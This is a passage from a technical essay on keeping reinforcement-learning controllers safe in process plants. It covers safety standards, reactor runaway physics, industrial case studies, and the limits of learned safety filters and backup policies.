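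Sha's introductory example is sorting a list. A fast but unproven program sorts the list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. The combination always delivers a sorted list, even if a person replaces the fast program.

A plant is harder because nobody can inspect the result of a valve movement before making it. The switching rule therefore has to be based on the plant's state and hand over control while the simple controller can still recover. Engineers usually work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, often as a single formula, so the check during operation is one comparison. Hans and colleagues use the same loop when a basic controller serves as the backup policy, but in Simplex, engineers write the switching rule by hand, without using the learner's data.

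Sha also compared this with building several complex controllers and letting them vote. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on the paper, summarises the result: splitting the development budget can improve reliability or reduce it, and a simple, reliable core matters more than diversity. A rough calculation shows why. The usual formula for the chance of running for a time $t$ without failure is $R(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. Suppose that $\lambda$ is proportional to a controller's complexity divided by the effort spent on it, that failures are independent, and that the simple controller is a tenth as complex as the others. The second period in the table is a hundred times shorter than the first:

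| Use of the budget | Works for the long period | Works for the short period |
|---|---|---|
| All on one complex controller | 37% | 99.0% |
| A third each on three complex controllers, majority vote | 0.7% | 99.7% |
| Half on a simple controller (the other half on a complex one) | 82% | 99.8% |

The last row counts only the simple controller, because safety depends on it alone once the complex one has failed. It also assumes that the switching rule works perfectly. A faulty rule would undo the benefit, so the rule must be as simple and well tested as the simple controller.

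### What a safety function means in a process plant

Process engineers already work to standards for this kind of protection. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduces IEC 61508's definition of a safety function as one meant to bring the equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, "in respect of a specific hazardous event". One example is stopping the feed within five seconds if the reactor exceeds 120 °C, which a sensor, a logic unit and a valve carry out together.

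A learned safety function, by contrast, only produces a score, and some other component has to act on it. It also usually combines every kind of damage into one number, whereas engineers write a separate IEC function for each hazard.

The two also use probability differently. A safety critic's score estimates how likely the plant is to fail, but it contains no information about how often the critic is wrong. In IEC 61508, the probability describes the protection itself: how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. The standard divides this probability of failure on demand into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SIL):

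| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* gives these bands but mistakenly labels them "per hour". The standard's hourly figures are for functions that work continuously or very often.

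Engineers can estimate the probability of failure on demand from the failure rates of the parts. If a device fails unnoticed at a rate $\lambda$ and staff test it at intervals of $T$, it is out of order for about $\lambda T/2$ of the time. A sensor that fails once in 100 years, a logic unit that fails once in 1,000 and a valve that fails once in 50 have a combined failure rate of 0.031 a year. With a yearly test, the probability is about 0.016, which is in the SIL 1 band. Testing twice a year halves it to about 0.008, which is in the SIL 2 band. There is no comparable calculation for a neural network, because its errors don't come from parts wearing out.

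The sum covers only random hardware failures. Safety integrity also includes systematic failures such as software errors, as IEC (2022) notes in its introduction to the standard. For example, a trip set to the wrong temperature will fail every time, however often someone tests the valve.

A learner can also undermine this protection without altering it, by causing more situations in which it is needed. Suppose the trip fails on one demand in 200. If the basic controller lets the reactor overheat once in ten years, the trip should fail to stop it about once in 2,000 years. If a learner causes the same overheating once a year, the same trip should fail to stop it about once in 200 years, which is ten times as often.

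### Learned components in standards and law

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by how closely they bear on safety functions. At Level C, the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. The report's example is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. At Level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two sufficiently.

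A footnote to the report's classification table allows learning during operation only at Level D. At every other level, training has to end during development. A controller that continues to explore and learn during operation, and triggers the trip more often as it does, would therefore seem to fall outside what the table allows, even with an independent interlock. The report offers this classification only as an example, but it is stricter than just requiring that the learner cannot switch the interlock off.

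The report also divides the technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, and Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no suitable methods were known when the report came out. The report places deep learning models in Class II or III. This classification doesn't ban them, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety systems. Its suggested architectures include a backup function designed with "non-AI" techniques and a supervisor that keeps the learned component within limits. The monitor that triggers the backup may also use AI, but the designers then have to consider how independent it is from the component it checks.

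TR 5469 dates from January 2024 and is still current, but it only gives information. A successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. TS 22440 covers learned components inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project entry. No part of the series appears to have been published yet.

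The EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The wording seems to refer to components that keep learning in use. The testing company Intertek (2025) reads it more broadly and includes models whose training has ended, arguing that they evolved during training. This is one company's interpretation, but under it the requirement would cover most learned safety functions.

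The AI Act's high-risk category includes certain safety components. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition of these components. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for performance optimisation or other purposes unrelated to safety doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

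A safety critic meant to prevent injuries would thus be a safety component, while a task policy that only saves energy might not be. An operator could argue that an independent interlock keeps a failure of the task policy from endangering anyone, which would give companies a legal reason to keep protection outside the learner. It is unclear whether regulators will accept that argument. It is also unclear how they would treat an optimiser that could wreck a turbine without hurting anyone, because the general definition mentions property but the exception for dangerous failures does not.

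The Omnibus also postponed the obligations to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Machinery now follows a different route. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission will write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation itself. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, but their exact content is not yet decided.

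### Deriving a trip from the physics of a reactor

None of these rules specifies where to set a limit. For chemical reactors, engineers can calculate it from a heat balance. Many reactions release heat and speed up as they get hotter, so heat production grows roughly exponentially with temperature. Cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant. Above a certain temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the temperature keeps rising by itself, which is called thermal runaway.

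The simplest model goes back to the chemist Nikolai Semenov. Let $T_c$ be the coolant temperature, $E$ the reaction's activation energy (a measure of how strongly its speed depends on temperature) and $R$ the gas constant. It is convenient to measure the reactor's temperature above the coolant in units of $RT_c^2/E$ and call the result $\theta$. The balance is then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=b\left(\psi e^{\theta}-\theta\right)$$

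where $b$ is the strength of the cooling and $\psi$ compares heat production at the coolant's temperature with that cooling. The first term in the bracket is heating and the second is cooling. If $\psi$ is below $1/e\approx0.368$, the two are equal at two temperatures. The reactor settles at the lower one, and the upper one is the point of no return. If $\psi$ is above 0.368, they are never equal and the reactor always runs away.

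For an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol and coolant at 67 °C, one unit of $\theta$ is 9.6 °C. The model gives these temperatures, all in degrees above the coolant:

| $\psi$ | Reactor settles at | Small differences start to grow at | No return above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 °C | 22.1 °C | 34.4 °C |
| 0.2 | 2.5 °C | 15.5 °C | 24.4 °C |
| 0.3 | 4.7 °C | 11.6 °C | 17.1 °C |
| 0.368 | 9.6 °C | 9.6 °C | 9.6 °C |

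With $\psi=0.3$, the reactor can't be recovered above about 84 °C unless it gets more cooling. The vessel might withstand much higher temperatures, so a trip set at its limit would act too late. A trip set 8 °C above the coolant temperature acts before the point of no return in every row and doesn't interfere with normal operation in the first three.

In this model, a learner could also cause trouble while saving energy. Suppose $\psi$ is 0.2 and the learner lets the coolant warm up by 7 °C. The reaction speeds up, $\psi$ rises to about 0.39, and the reactor no longer has a temperature at which it can settle. The trip acts when the reactor reaches 82 °C, 8 °C above the warmer coolant. Sounding an alarm would not be enough to save the reactor, but if the trip can quickly bring the coolant back to 67 °C, the reactor recovers, because it is then 15 °C above the coolant and the limit for $\psi=0.2$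 is 24.4 °C.

The third column of the table comes from a *divergence* criterion, which tests whether two slightly different states of the reactor move closer together or further apart. In this model they move apart once $\psi e^{\theta}$ exceeds 1. The reactor still cools by itself at that point, but more slowly the hotter it gets. The criterion therefore triggers a warning before the point of no return, and it adjusts to the reaction, unlike a fixed temperature limit. Real criteria also account for the reactants being used up, and researchers are still improving them. *A refined divergence-based runaway detection criterion for tubular reactors* (Andriani, Pio and colleagues, 2026) deals with reactors in which the mixture flows through a long tube.

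*Reactor runaway aware RL Agents for safe reactor operation* (Fricz, Szatmári and colleagues, 2026) combines such criteria with reinforcement learning. In *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*, co-author Kummer describes runaway criteria as the means of detecting a runaway and asks how heavily to penalise the agent for unsafe behaviour. He lists a laboratory pilot plant as future work. A penalty inside the learner shapes what the agent learns but can't stop an action. The same criterion connected to a separate trip would act regardless of what the agent had learned, and a plant could use it both ways.

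Knowing the physics doesn't ensure that anyone installs the protection. The Joint Research Centre's *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes a company whose research unit recommended tests of the reaction and a shutdown system in 1989, but the production site adopted neither. Management later switched to a more dangerous version of the process and scaled it up without the usual review. The rupture disks, which relieve excess pressure, were too small for either of the runaway reactions the company could have foreseen. A learner that gradually moves a plant into new operating conditions is also changing the process, so somebody has to check that the old trips still protect the plant.

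### Fixed limits and states beyond rescue

The main objection to hand-built limits is that most check only present values, so they can act too late, like an interlock set at BurnSim's damaging level of humming. TR 5469 likewise warns that simple limits on a controller's output are usually unsuitable for systems with dynamics, because the plant doesn't respond instantly. It recommends barrier functions instead and suggests using them to decide when to switch to a conventional controller, much as Simplex does.

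Defenders of simple limits can reply that engineers should set them with a margin. In BurnSim, a turbine that starts within two fixed limits never breaks, whatever the learner proposes. The fuel may never exceed 0.80, and the interlock cuts the fuel at every step while the humming is above 1.2. In the worst permitted case, the fuel is at 0.80, the humming is at exactly 1.2, and the learner chooses "keep". The humming rises to 1.92, and the interlock starts cutting the fuel. The humming still climbs to 6.92, but the lowest reward is −0.86, just above the fatal threshold of −1.

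Because of the margin, the turbine can no longer reach a fuel level of 0.85, although a good backup policy could still save it there. TR 5469 also points out that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it just imitates the limiter.

The two numbers also come from BurnSim's equations, so this reply relies partly on the model-based view. But engineers do the calculation once, in advance, and can add a margin for what they don't know. If the humming might grow 5% faster at each step, for example, they would have to lower the trip from 1.2 to about 0.88. On a plant with dozens of interacting variables, it may be impossible to find a few fixed numbers that are both safe and useful. A barrier function or a simulated backup run has a clear advantage there.

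### A distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The longest-running industrial example is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes because the existing automatic controllers hadn't managed to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Since 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa has adjusted the valves instead.

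In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials says "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The team trained the controller in a simulator built from plant data. Engineers examined its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain an action or see the energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. The controller operated the valves directly only after this period, and within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

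The first period of direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeovers or off-specification product. Over the following year, the controller coped with seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. The company says the controller has run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Process Worldwide reported that ENEOS formally adopted the system after about a year of field testing, which the four years seem to include.

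Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, which covers a talk at Yokogawa's own conference. The reports in Process Worldwide and JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* largely repeat statements from the companies, and there appears to be no independent audit. The accounts agree on the start dates and the length of the first run, but the savings and the absence of problems are the companies' own claims. The comparison with manual control also gives little indication of how a better automatic controller would have performed.

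None of the three accounts includes how often the rule-based limits or the interlocks had to act, so an outsider can't tell whether the controller was safe by itself or whether the limits regularly corrected it. The training also took place in a simulator. The column is good evidence that a trained policy can work for years behind conventional protection, but it doesn't show that a learner could explore safely on the plant.

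### Google's data centres in 2018

Google had used the same kind of arrangement for cooling its data centres some years earlier. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted the effect of possible actions on energy use, and the program discarded actions in which it had little confidence. (The post doesn't mention reinforcement learning, which is consistent with Rawat's caution about counting this case.)

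The cloud program then checked each action against a list of safety constraints written by the data-centre operators, and the local control system checked it again on site against its own constraints. The cloud program didn't control this second check, so it could still catch the program's errors. If the AI broke a constraint, the system automatically went to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the site's existing rules at any time, and the transfer was gradual to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

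Gamble and Gao, also describing their own company's system, report that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They had deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which they acknowledge reduced the savings, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Widening it reduces the margin that makes simple limits adequate, so engineers would have to recalculate the limits each time.

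## Can the risk estimate be trusted where data are scarce?

When operators let a learner work in a wider range, as Google planned to, the plant enters states with few or no past records. A learned safety function has little data to support its estimates in these states, and its errors there can do the most harm.

A well-run plant's records contain few examples of damage. If only one record in 100,000 reaches an alarm level, a function that rates every action as safe is right 99.999% of the time but misses every dangerous action. Exploration also involves actions that aren't in the records, so the function has to extrapolate and its estimate can be far too optimistic, as the quadratic fit was in BurnSim. If a basic controller has always responded in the same way, the function may not learn the effect of actions at all, as the chiller team found.

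Good records also go out of date as the plant changes. In BurnSim, "increase" at a fuel level of 0.80 with humming of 0.58 has a stored minimum reward of −0.23, so the safety function accepts it. If wear makes the humming grow 5% faster at each step, the same action followed by the same backup policy leads to a fatal minimum of −1.72, but the stored value is still −0.23. Corrupted measurements can cause similar errors in every method, because the function then scores a state that the plant isn't in.

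### How a search finds the errors

A false-safe rate measured on random actions can be misleading, because the task policy doesn't choose at random. Suppose a controller considers 100,000 candidate actions at each decision, as the one in the chiller trials could, and the safety function mistakenly approves one dangerous action per 10,000 candidates. About ten dangerous actions then remain among those the task policy can choose.

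The controller normally picks the action with the best predicted result, and plants often perform best close to their limits. If the ten wrongly approved actions have slightly higher predicted output than all the others, the controller will pick one of them every time. If it instead picked at random from the approved candidates, and most candidates passed, it would pick a dangerous one about once in 10,000 decisions, which is once in five weeks with a decision every five minutes.

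That is the worst case. Errors also tend to cluster, because similar actions get similar scores. The average of ten errors per state could come from 1,000 errors in one state out of a hundred and none in the other 99. The controller would then choose a dangerous action in at most 1% of its decisions, which is still about three times a day.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a related result for controllers that plan with an inaccurate model. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some policy A above a policy B that earns more in reality. If policies may change their rules over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all as equal. A similar result holds for large sets of policies with fixed rules. The theorem compares returns, not damage, and the difference between the two policies may be small. It shows that such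 ranking errors almost always exist, but not how often a search will find them or how much harm they will do.

### What a clean record proves

Operators may reply that their controller has run for a long time without trouble. To see how much this proves, suppose that harmful events occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

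$$\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The ENEOS column ran for its first 840 hours without a manual takeover. At 95% confidence, this rules out only rates above one takeover per 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. A controller that needed a takeover once a year on average would get through 840 hours without one about 91% of the time.

If the company is right that four years of continuous operation (about 35,000 hours) produced no model-related problems, we can rule out rates above one problem in about 16 months. Showing that a controller causes damage less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years of operation without damage.

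The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. The first ENEOS run lasted from January to February, so it provides little evidence about the rate in summer. Each change to the plant or the policy may also change the rate, which would make the earlier hours weaker evidence about the current one.

A record with no takeovers doesn't rule out damage, because equipment can wear faster than usual without anybody noticing. The record also covers the whole installation, including its interlocks, not just the learned part.

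### Ensembles and safety margins

One remedy is to train several networks and add a margin to their mean prediction where they disagree. The chiller team's check required the mean prediction plus one standard deviation to stay below the limit. If prediction errors are normally distributed and the networks' disagreement measures them correctly, this check would wrongly approve about 16% of the actions whose true reading is just over the limit. A larger search needs a larger margin because it tests more such actions. If the errors are also independent, testing 100,000 of these actions would produce about 16,000 wrong approvals with a margin of one standard deviation, about 135 with a margin of three, and about 3 with a margin of four.

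However, the networks may agree and still be wrong, because they usually learn from the same records, so an ensemble alone provides no guarantee. The risk also depends on how the filter combines the scores. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025), the filter lets the task action through if at least one of five safety functions approves it. If each function wrongly approved 1% of dangerous actions, independently of the others, this rule would approve almost 5% of them. Requiring all five to approve would let almost no dangerous actions through, but it would also reject more safe ones.

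*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* does average the more pessimistic scores. But its filter also corrects the action less when the critics disagree more. The size of the correction is

$$\frac{\text{shortfall}}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda_s}\,\lVert a\rVert$$

where the shortfall is the amount by which the action misses the safety condition, $a$ describes how strongly the score responds to the action, $\sigma$ is the disagreement and $\lambda_s$ is a penalty for falling short. With $\lVert a\rVert$ and $\lambda_s$ both equal to 1, the filter makes the full correction if the critics agree and only half of it if $\sigma$ is 1. This may avoid violent corrections based on poor estimates in a walking robot. In a plant with a working backup policy, it would seem safer to hand over control when the critics disagree.

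### Bayesian risk estimates

A Bayesian method starts with a belief about how the plant behaves and updates it with every observation. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, count how often each action leads from one state to another. From these counts, the program calculates the expected risk over the next few steps and how uncertain that risk is. It then uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation:

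$$P(\text{risk}\ge\text{mean}+k\cdot\text{standard deviation})\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

For 95% confidence, $k$ is about 4.36. Suppose an action has caused no damage in 20 trials, and the initial belief is equivalent to one harmful and one harmless trial. The expected risk is then 4.5%, its standard deviation is 4.3%, and the upper bound is about 23%. A plain average of the 20 trials would give a risk of zero.

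The initial belief strongly affects the risk estimate when data are scarce. If that belief had been equivalent to one harmful and 99 harmless trials, the same 20 observations would give an upper bound of about 4.4%. An engineer can defend either initial belief, but the 20 trials aren't enough to determine which is right.

Mitta and colleagues also assume that the plant has finitely many states and that the program can recognise unsafe states a few steps away. They approximate the mean and standard deviation, so the bound is approximate too. They calculate risk as if the program will choose the action with the lowest estimated risk at each later step. This again favours actions whose risk has been underestimated, because the lowest of several uncertain estimates is often too low.

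Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle continuous states. They show that the probability of leaving the safe region in one step is at most

$$\delta=e^{-\beta m}$$

where $m$ is a safety margin and $\beta$ is how strongly the safety condition weighs bad outcomes. With $m=3$ and $\beta=1$, the limit is 5%. Doubling $\beta$ lowers it to 0.25%, provided that the plant can meet the stricter condition. Even then, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 100 steps is only 78%.

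This guarantee requires a known probability distribution over the plant's possible dynamics. Lederer and colleagues don't consider this restrictive, because Gaussian processes or ensembles can supply one. But those methods learn the distribution from recorded data, so it is least certain in the states where the guarantee matters most. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) points out that Bayesian methods for estimating where a function crosses a threshold make a similar assumption. Their accuracy guarantees hold only if the function comes from a Gaussian process.

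### Calibration on held-out data

*Conformal prediction* needs no such distribution. Engineers set aside some cases that the safety function wasn't trained on and measure how much it overestimates safety in each. With 99 such cases and a permitted error rate of 5%, they take the 95th-smallest overestimate and subtract it from every future score. For a new case drawn in the same way, the corrected score will overestimate safety at most 5% of the time, however inaccurate the safety function is.

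The 5% is an average over all cases, so the errors may all fall in the dangerous states. If only 2% of the cases are close to damage, the function can be wrong in every one of them and still meet the target. A stricter target needs more data. For example, an error rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 held-out cases. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that even a calibrated set of reachable states need not be close to the true set.

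The new case must also come from the same distribution as the old ones. A task policy that picks the best of 100,000 approved actions breaks this condition, because it may favor actions that were approved by mistake. Calibration can also break it, because a stricter filter switches to the backup policy earlier and takes the plant into different states.

Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this shift, and their experiment suggests that it matters. In their simulation, a car overtook one vehicle while another approached. They trained five safety functions that differed only in their random starting weights and calibrated them on 10,000 states. Without a filter, the car broke the safety rules in 46% of 50 runs. With a filter, it broke them in 2% to 22% of runs, depending on which of the five functions was used. The function with the highest rate had received the largest safety margin, and they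 suspect that it called the backup policy in states unfamiliar to that policy.

Luck in training also had a large effect in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025). The method made no mistakes in three runs with the best pretrained safety policy, but more than 25 with the worst.

To deal with the shift, Tabbara and colleagues retest the finished system in $N$ complete runs from random starting states. If $k$ runs fail, the probability that a new run stays safe follows a Beta$(N-k,\,k+1)$ distribution. With no failures, this gives an upper bound of about $3/N$ on the chance of failure, as in the calculation for clean hours. The full ensemble failed in 2 of 50 runs (4%), which gives a 95% upper bound of about 12%. The bound covers the filter, the task policy and the backup policy together, but only under the test conditions. If the task policy kept learning, the bound would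 soon no longer apply.

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the margin while the system is running. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), the filter compares each safety prediction with an updated value one step later. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin, the filter becomes stricter; otherwise it relaxes slightly. At the paper's settings, one error tightens the filter as much as four error-free steps relax it, so the long-run error rate settles at 20% or less.

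This kind of guarantee suits a system that can recover from errors. The filter learns from an error only after making it, and the first error may destroy a plant. The updated value also comes from the learned function, so an error shared by both values can go unnoticed.

Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car whose speed and steering varied more than in training. They counted the steps on which the learned safety value fell below a threshold, in runs of about 600 steps:

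| Conditions | Fixed threshold | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Varying speed | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Varying steering | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The adaptive filter did better in all four conditions. But these counts are based on the learned function's output, not on collisions, so they can't include dangers that the function doesn't detect.

### Proofs about small networks

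A verification program can calculate limits on a small network's output for a whole range of inputs. Engineers could use it to prove, for example, that a safety function rejects every action in BurnSim when the fuel level is 0.90 and the humming is between 0.74 and 10. Testing individual states cannot prove this, because an error could lie between two test points. Exact verification slows down rapidly as networks grow.

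The proof covers only the network, though, not the turbine. The limit of about 0.73, above which the turbine can't be saved, comes from BurnSim's equations. If engineers had to estimate that limit from data and got 1.5, the verification program could still prove that the network always follows the incorrect limit.

### Measured errors under changed conditions

Shithil and Liu measured how many unsafe runs their SEVI critic detected in familiar and in changed conditions. They altered the images and the task set-up in two simulated tasks. In the real USB task, they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. These are the shares of unsafe runs that three types of critic missed, first in familiar and then in changed conditions:

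| Task | Single critic | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block | 23% → 39% | 14% → 37% | 8% → 27% |
| Moving a nut | 77% → 62% | 61% → 66% | 34% → 52% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 42% → 49% | 18% → 57% | 18% → 43% |

Of these three critics, SEVI missed the fewest unsafe runs in changed conditions on every task, but it still missed roughly a quarter to a half of them. The single critic seems to have improved on the nut task, but only because it raised more alarms on safe and unsafe runs alike. Its false alarm rate on safe runs rose from 19% to 41%.

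The USB results also show why average calibration isn't enough. SEVI's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right, rose only from 0.07 to 0.09, while the share of unsafe runs it missed more than doubled. Its uncertainty estimate did respond to the amount of data, falling steadily in one failure region as Shithil and Liu added training runs from that region. These are robot tasks with camera images, so the percentages don't carry over to a process plant, but the results show that good performance in familiar conditions can hide a large loss of accuracy elsewhere.

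Checking actions with a learned model can help in unfamiliar conditions, even if the check isn't fully reliable there. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms for controlling blood sugar on simulated patients. Policies that had met the safety limits in training often broke them on new patients. A filter that checked each action with a learned model of the patient improved the time in the healthy range by 13–14%, even for the strong algorithms.

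### Can physics fill the gap?

Engineers who prefer a physical model of the plant can reply that physics still applies where records are missing, as it did in the overheated data hall. Such a model also has few constants, and the same ones govern safe and dangerous states, so drift in them can show up during ordinary operation.

In the reactor model from the previous section, suppose that $\psi$, which compares heat production with cooling, is 0.3. The reactor then settles 4.7 °C above the coolant. If deposits reduce the cooling by 14%, $\psi$ rises to 0.35 and the reactor settles 6.9 °C above the coolant. Engineers can notice the extra 2 °C and correct the model before $\psi$ reaches 0.368 and the reactor runs away. A neural network trained on the same readings might learn the new temperature without learning that a smaller temperature rise would now cause a runaway.

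But the model's output does not show when the model is wrong. If nobody updates the cooling constant and the deposits reduce the cooling by 25%, the model still predicts a stable reactor with the same confidence as before, although $\psi$ is now 0.4. A missing mechanism is worse than an outdated constant. If the mixture has a second reaction that starts only at high temperatures, data from ordinary operation contain no sign of it.

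An inaccurate model can also mislead a filter that corrects actions. The study of the four-legged robot compared two versions of its critic. One used a standard physics simulator to predict an action's effect, and the other learned the effect from recorded steps. When the real dynamics differ from the simulator's, the first version can push an action in the wrong direction. In simulated tests, the learned version performed better under changed conditions. This is some evidence for the data-based view where records are plentiful and the model is doubtful.

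Shorter predictions limit the effect of model errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which such errors can't cause more than a chosen amount of misranking. But a plant that recovers slowly needs long predictions. In BurnSim, for example, the backup policy took eight steps to return the turbine to a safe state.

### A test for a particular plant

General arguments can't decide which estimate is better for a given plant, but engineers could find out with a test that includes the search for actions:

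1. They choose a test limit that the plant can cross without harm, well below the damaging level, and decide in advance what false-safe rate they will accept.
2. They train both a learned safety function and a physical model to predict crossings of this limit, and then freeze them.
3. The task policy searches for the best action that the safety function under test approves. The plant carries it out, and the backup policy brings the plant back.
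4. They record whether the plant crossed the test limit, and repeat the trial in conditions missing from the training data, such as another season or the weeks after maintenance.

Each safety function needs its own trials, because the search will find different errors in each. If the plant never crosses the limit in $N$ independent trials, the false-safe rate among the selected actions is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials. If each trial lasts an hour, testing one safety function in one set of conditions takes 125 days.

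Even if the test succeeded, engineers would still have to judge how far the test limit is from actual damage. Retraining the safety function would also restart the count, so a function updated daily could never finish the test.

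## Will the backup policy work when it is called?

Even a perfect safety function only ensures that the backup policy is called in time. The backup policy then has to return the plant to safe operation, often from a state it has rarely or never handled.

Research papers often assume that the backup works. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) adds a learned policy to an existing controller and calls that controller's origin "immaterial", because the method assumes that the controller reaches its goal. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes a safe fallback controller. Its shield accepts an action only if every state that could follow lies within that controller's domain, but someone still has to determine that domain.

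*Policy Library CBF* (2026) defines a *backup policy* as one that provably brings the system into a region where it can stay safe. A *fallback policy* is only a candidate, which a program can check by simulating it for a limited time. By these definitions, a plant's basic controller is a fallback policy until engineers prove that it brings the plant into such a region.

### Twenty good years in the wrong states

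A basic controller that has run a plant safely for twenty years may still fail as a backup policy. During those years it mostly kept the plant in states that it handles well, and a learner trained to raise output takes the plant into other states.

BurnSim, the simplified turbine, shows how little such a record can reveal. Suppose one backup policy cuts fuel at every step and another only at every second step. The turbine climbs directly from zero to the fuel level shown, and then one of them takes over:

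| Fuel reached | Lowest reward, fast backup | Lowest reward, slow backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | −1.18 |
| 0.85 | −0.23 | −41.21 |

The two are almost equally good up to 0.75, but at 0.80 the slow one breaks the turbine.

A long run without takeovers doesn't show that the backup will work either. The learned controller at ENEOS Materials needed no manual takeover in its first 35 days, so that run didn't test the return to conventional control. A backup policy learned from records, such as the one learned from 324 transitions, is similarly unproven in states that its records don't include.

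### Slow valves and weak brakes

A backup policy can choose the right action and still fail because the equipment carries it out too late. In BurnSim, every step of delay at fuel level $f$ multiplies the later peak of the humming by $2f$. If the fast backup takes over at a fuel level of 0.70, the turbine survives a delay of up to eight steps before the fuel cuts begin. The limit falls to five steps at 0.75, two at 0.80 and none at 0.85. Engineers who test a backup in simulation therefore need to include the time it takes to measure, compute and move the valve.

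Actuators also have limits. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, give a simple example in which a single variable $x$ has to stay between −1 and 1:

$$\dot x=x^3+u,\qquad -0.5\le u\le 0.75$$

The term $x^3$ pushes $x$ away from zero, and the backup controller pushes it back. Above $x\approx0.59$, the controller is already pushing down as hard as it can. Above $x\approx0.79$, $x^3$ is greater than 0.5, so even full effort can't stop $x$ from rising. States between 0.79 and 1 are within the limit, but $x$ will go on to exceed it whatever the controller does. The actuator is stronger when $x$ is negative, so recovery is impossible only below about −0.91.

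Gacsi and colleagues point out that earlier designs often relied on physical intuition and didn't necessarily verify that the backup controller could hold the plant in its final region. Their method places this region where the actuators still have spare capacity. They also recommend making the region as large as possible, so that the backup can reach it sooner and depends less on the accuracy of the model.

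### Plants that cannot simply stop

A backup policy needs a final region to reach. For a vehicle, the obvious choice is a standstill. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a fallback that slows a taxiing aircraft when a detector finds the camera images unreliable, and may stop it completely if the problem continues.

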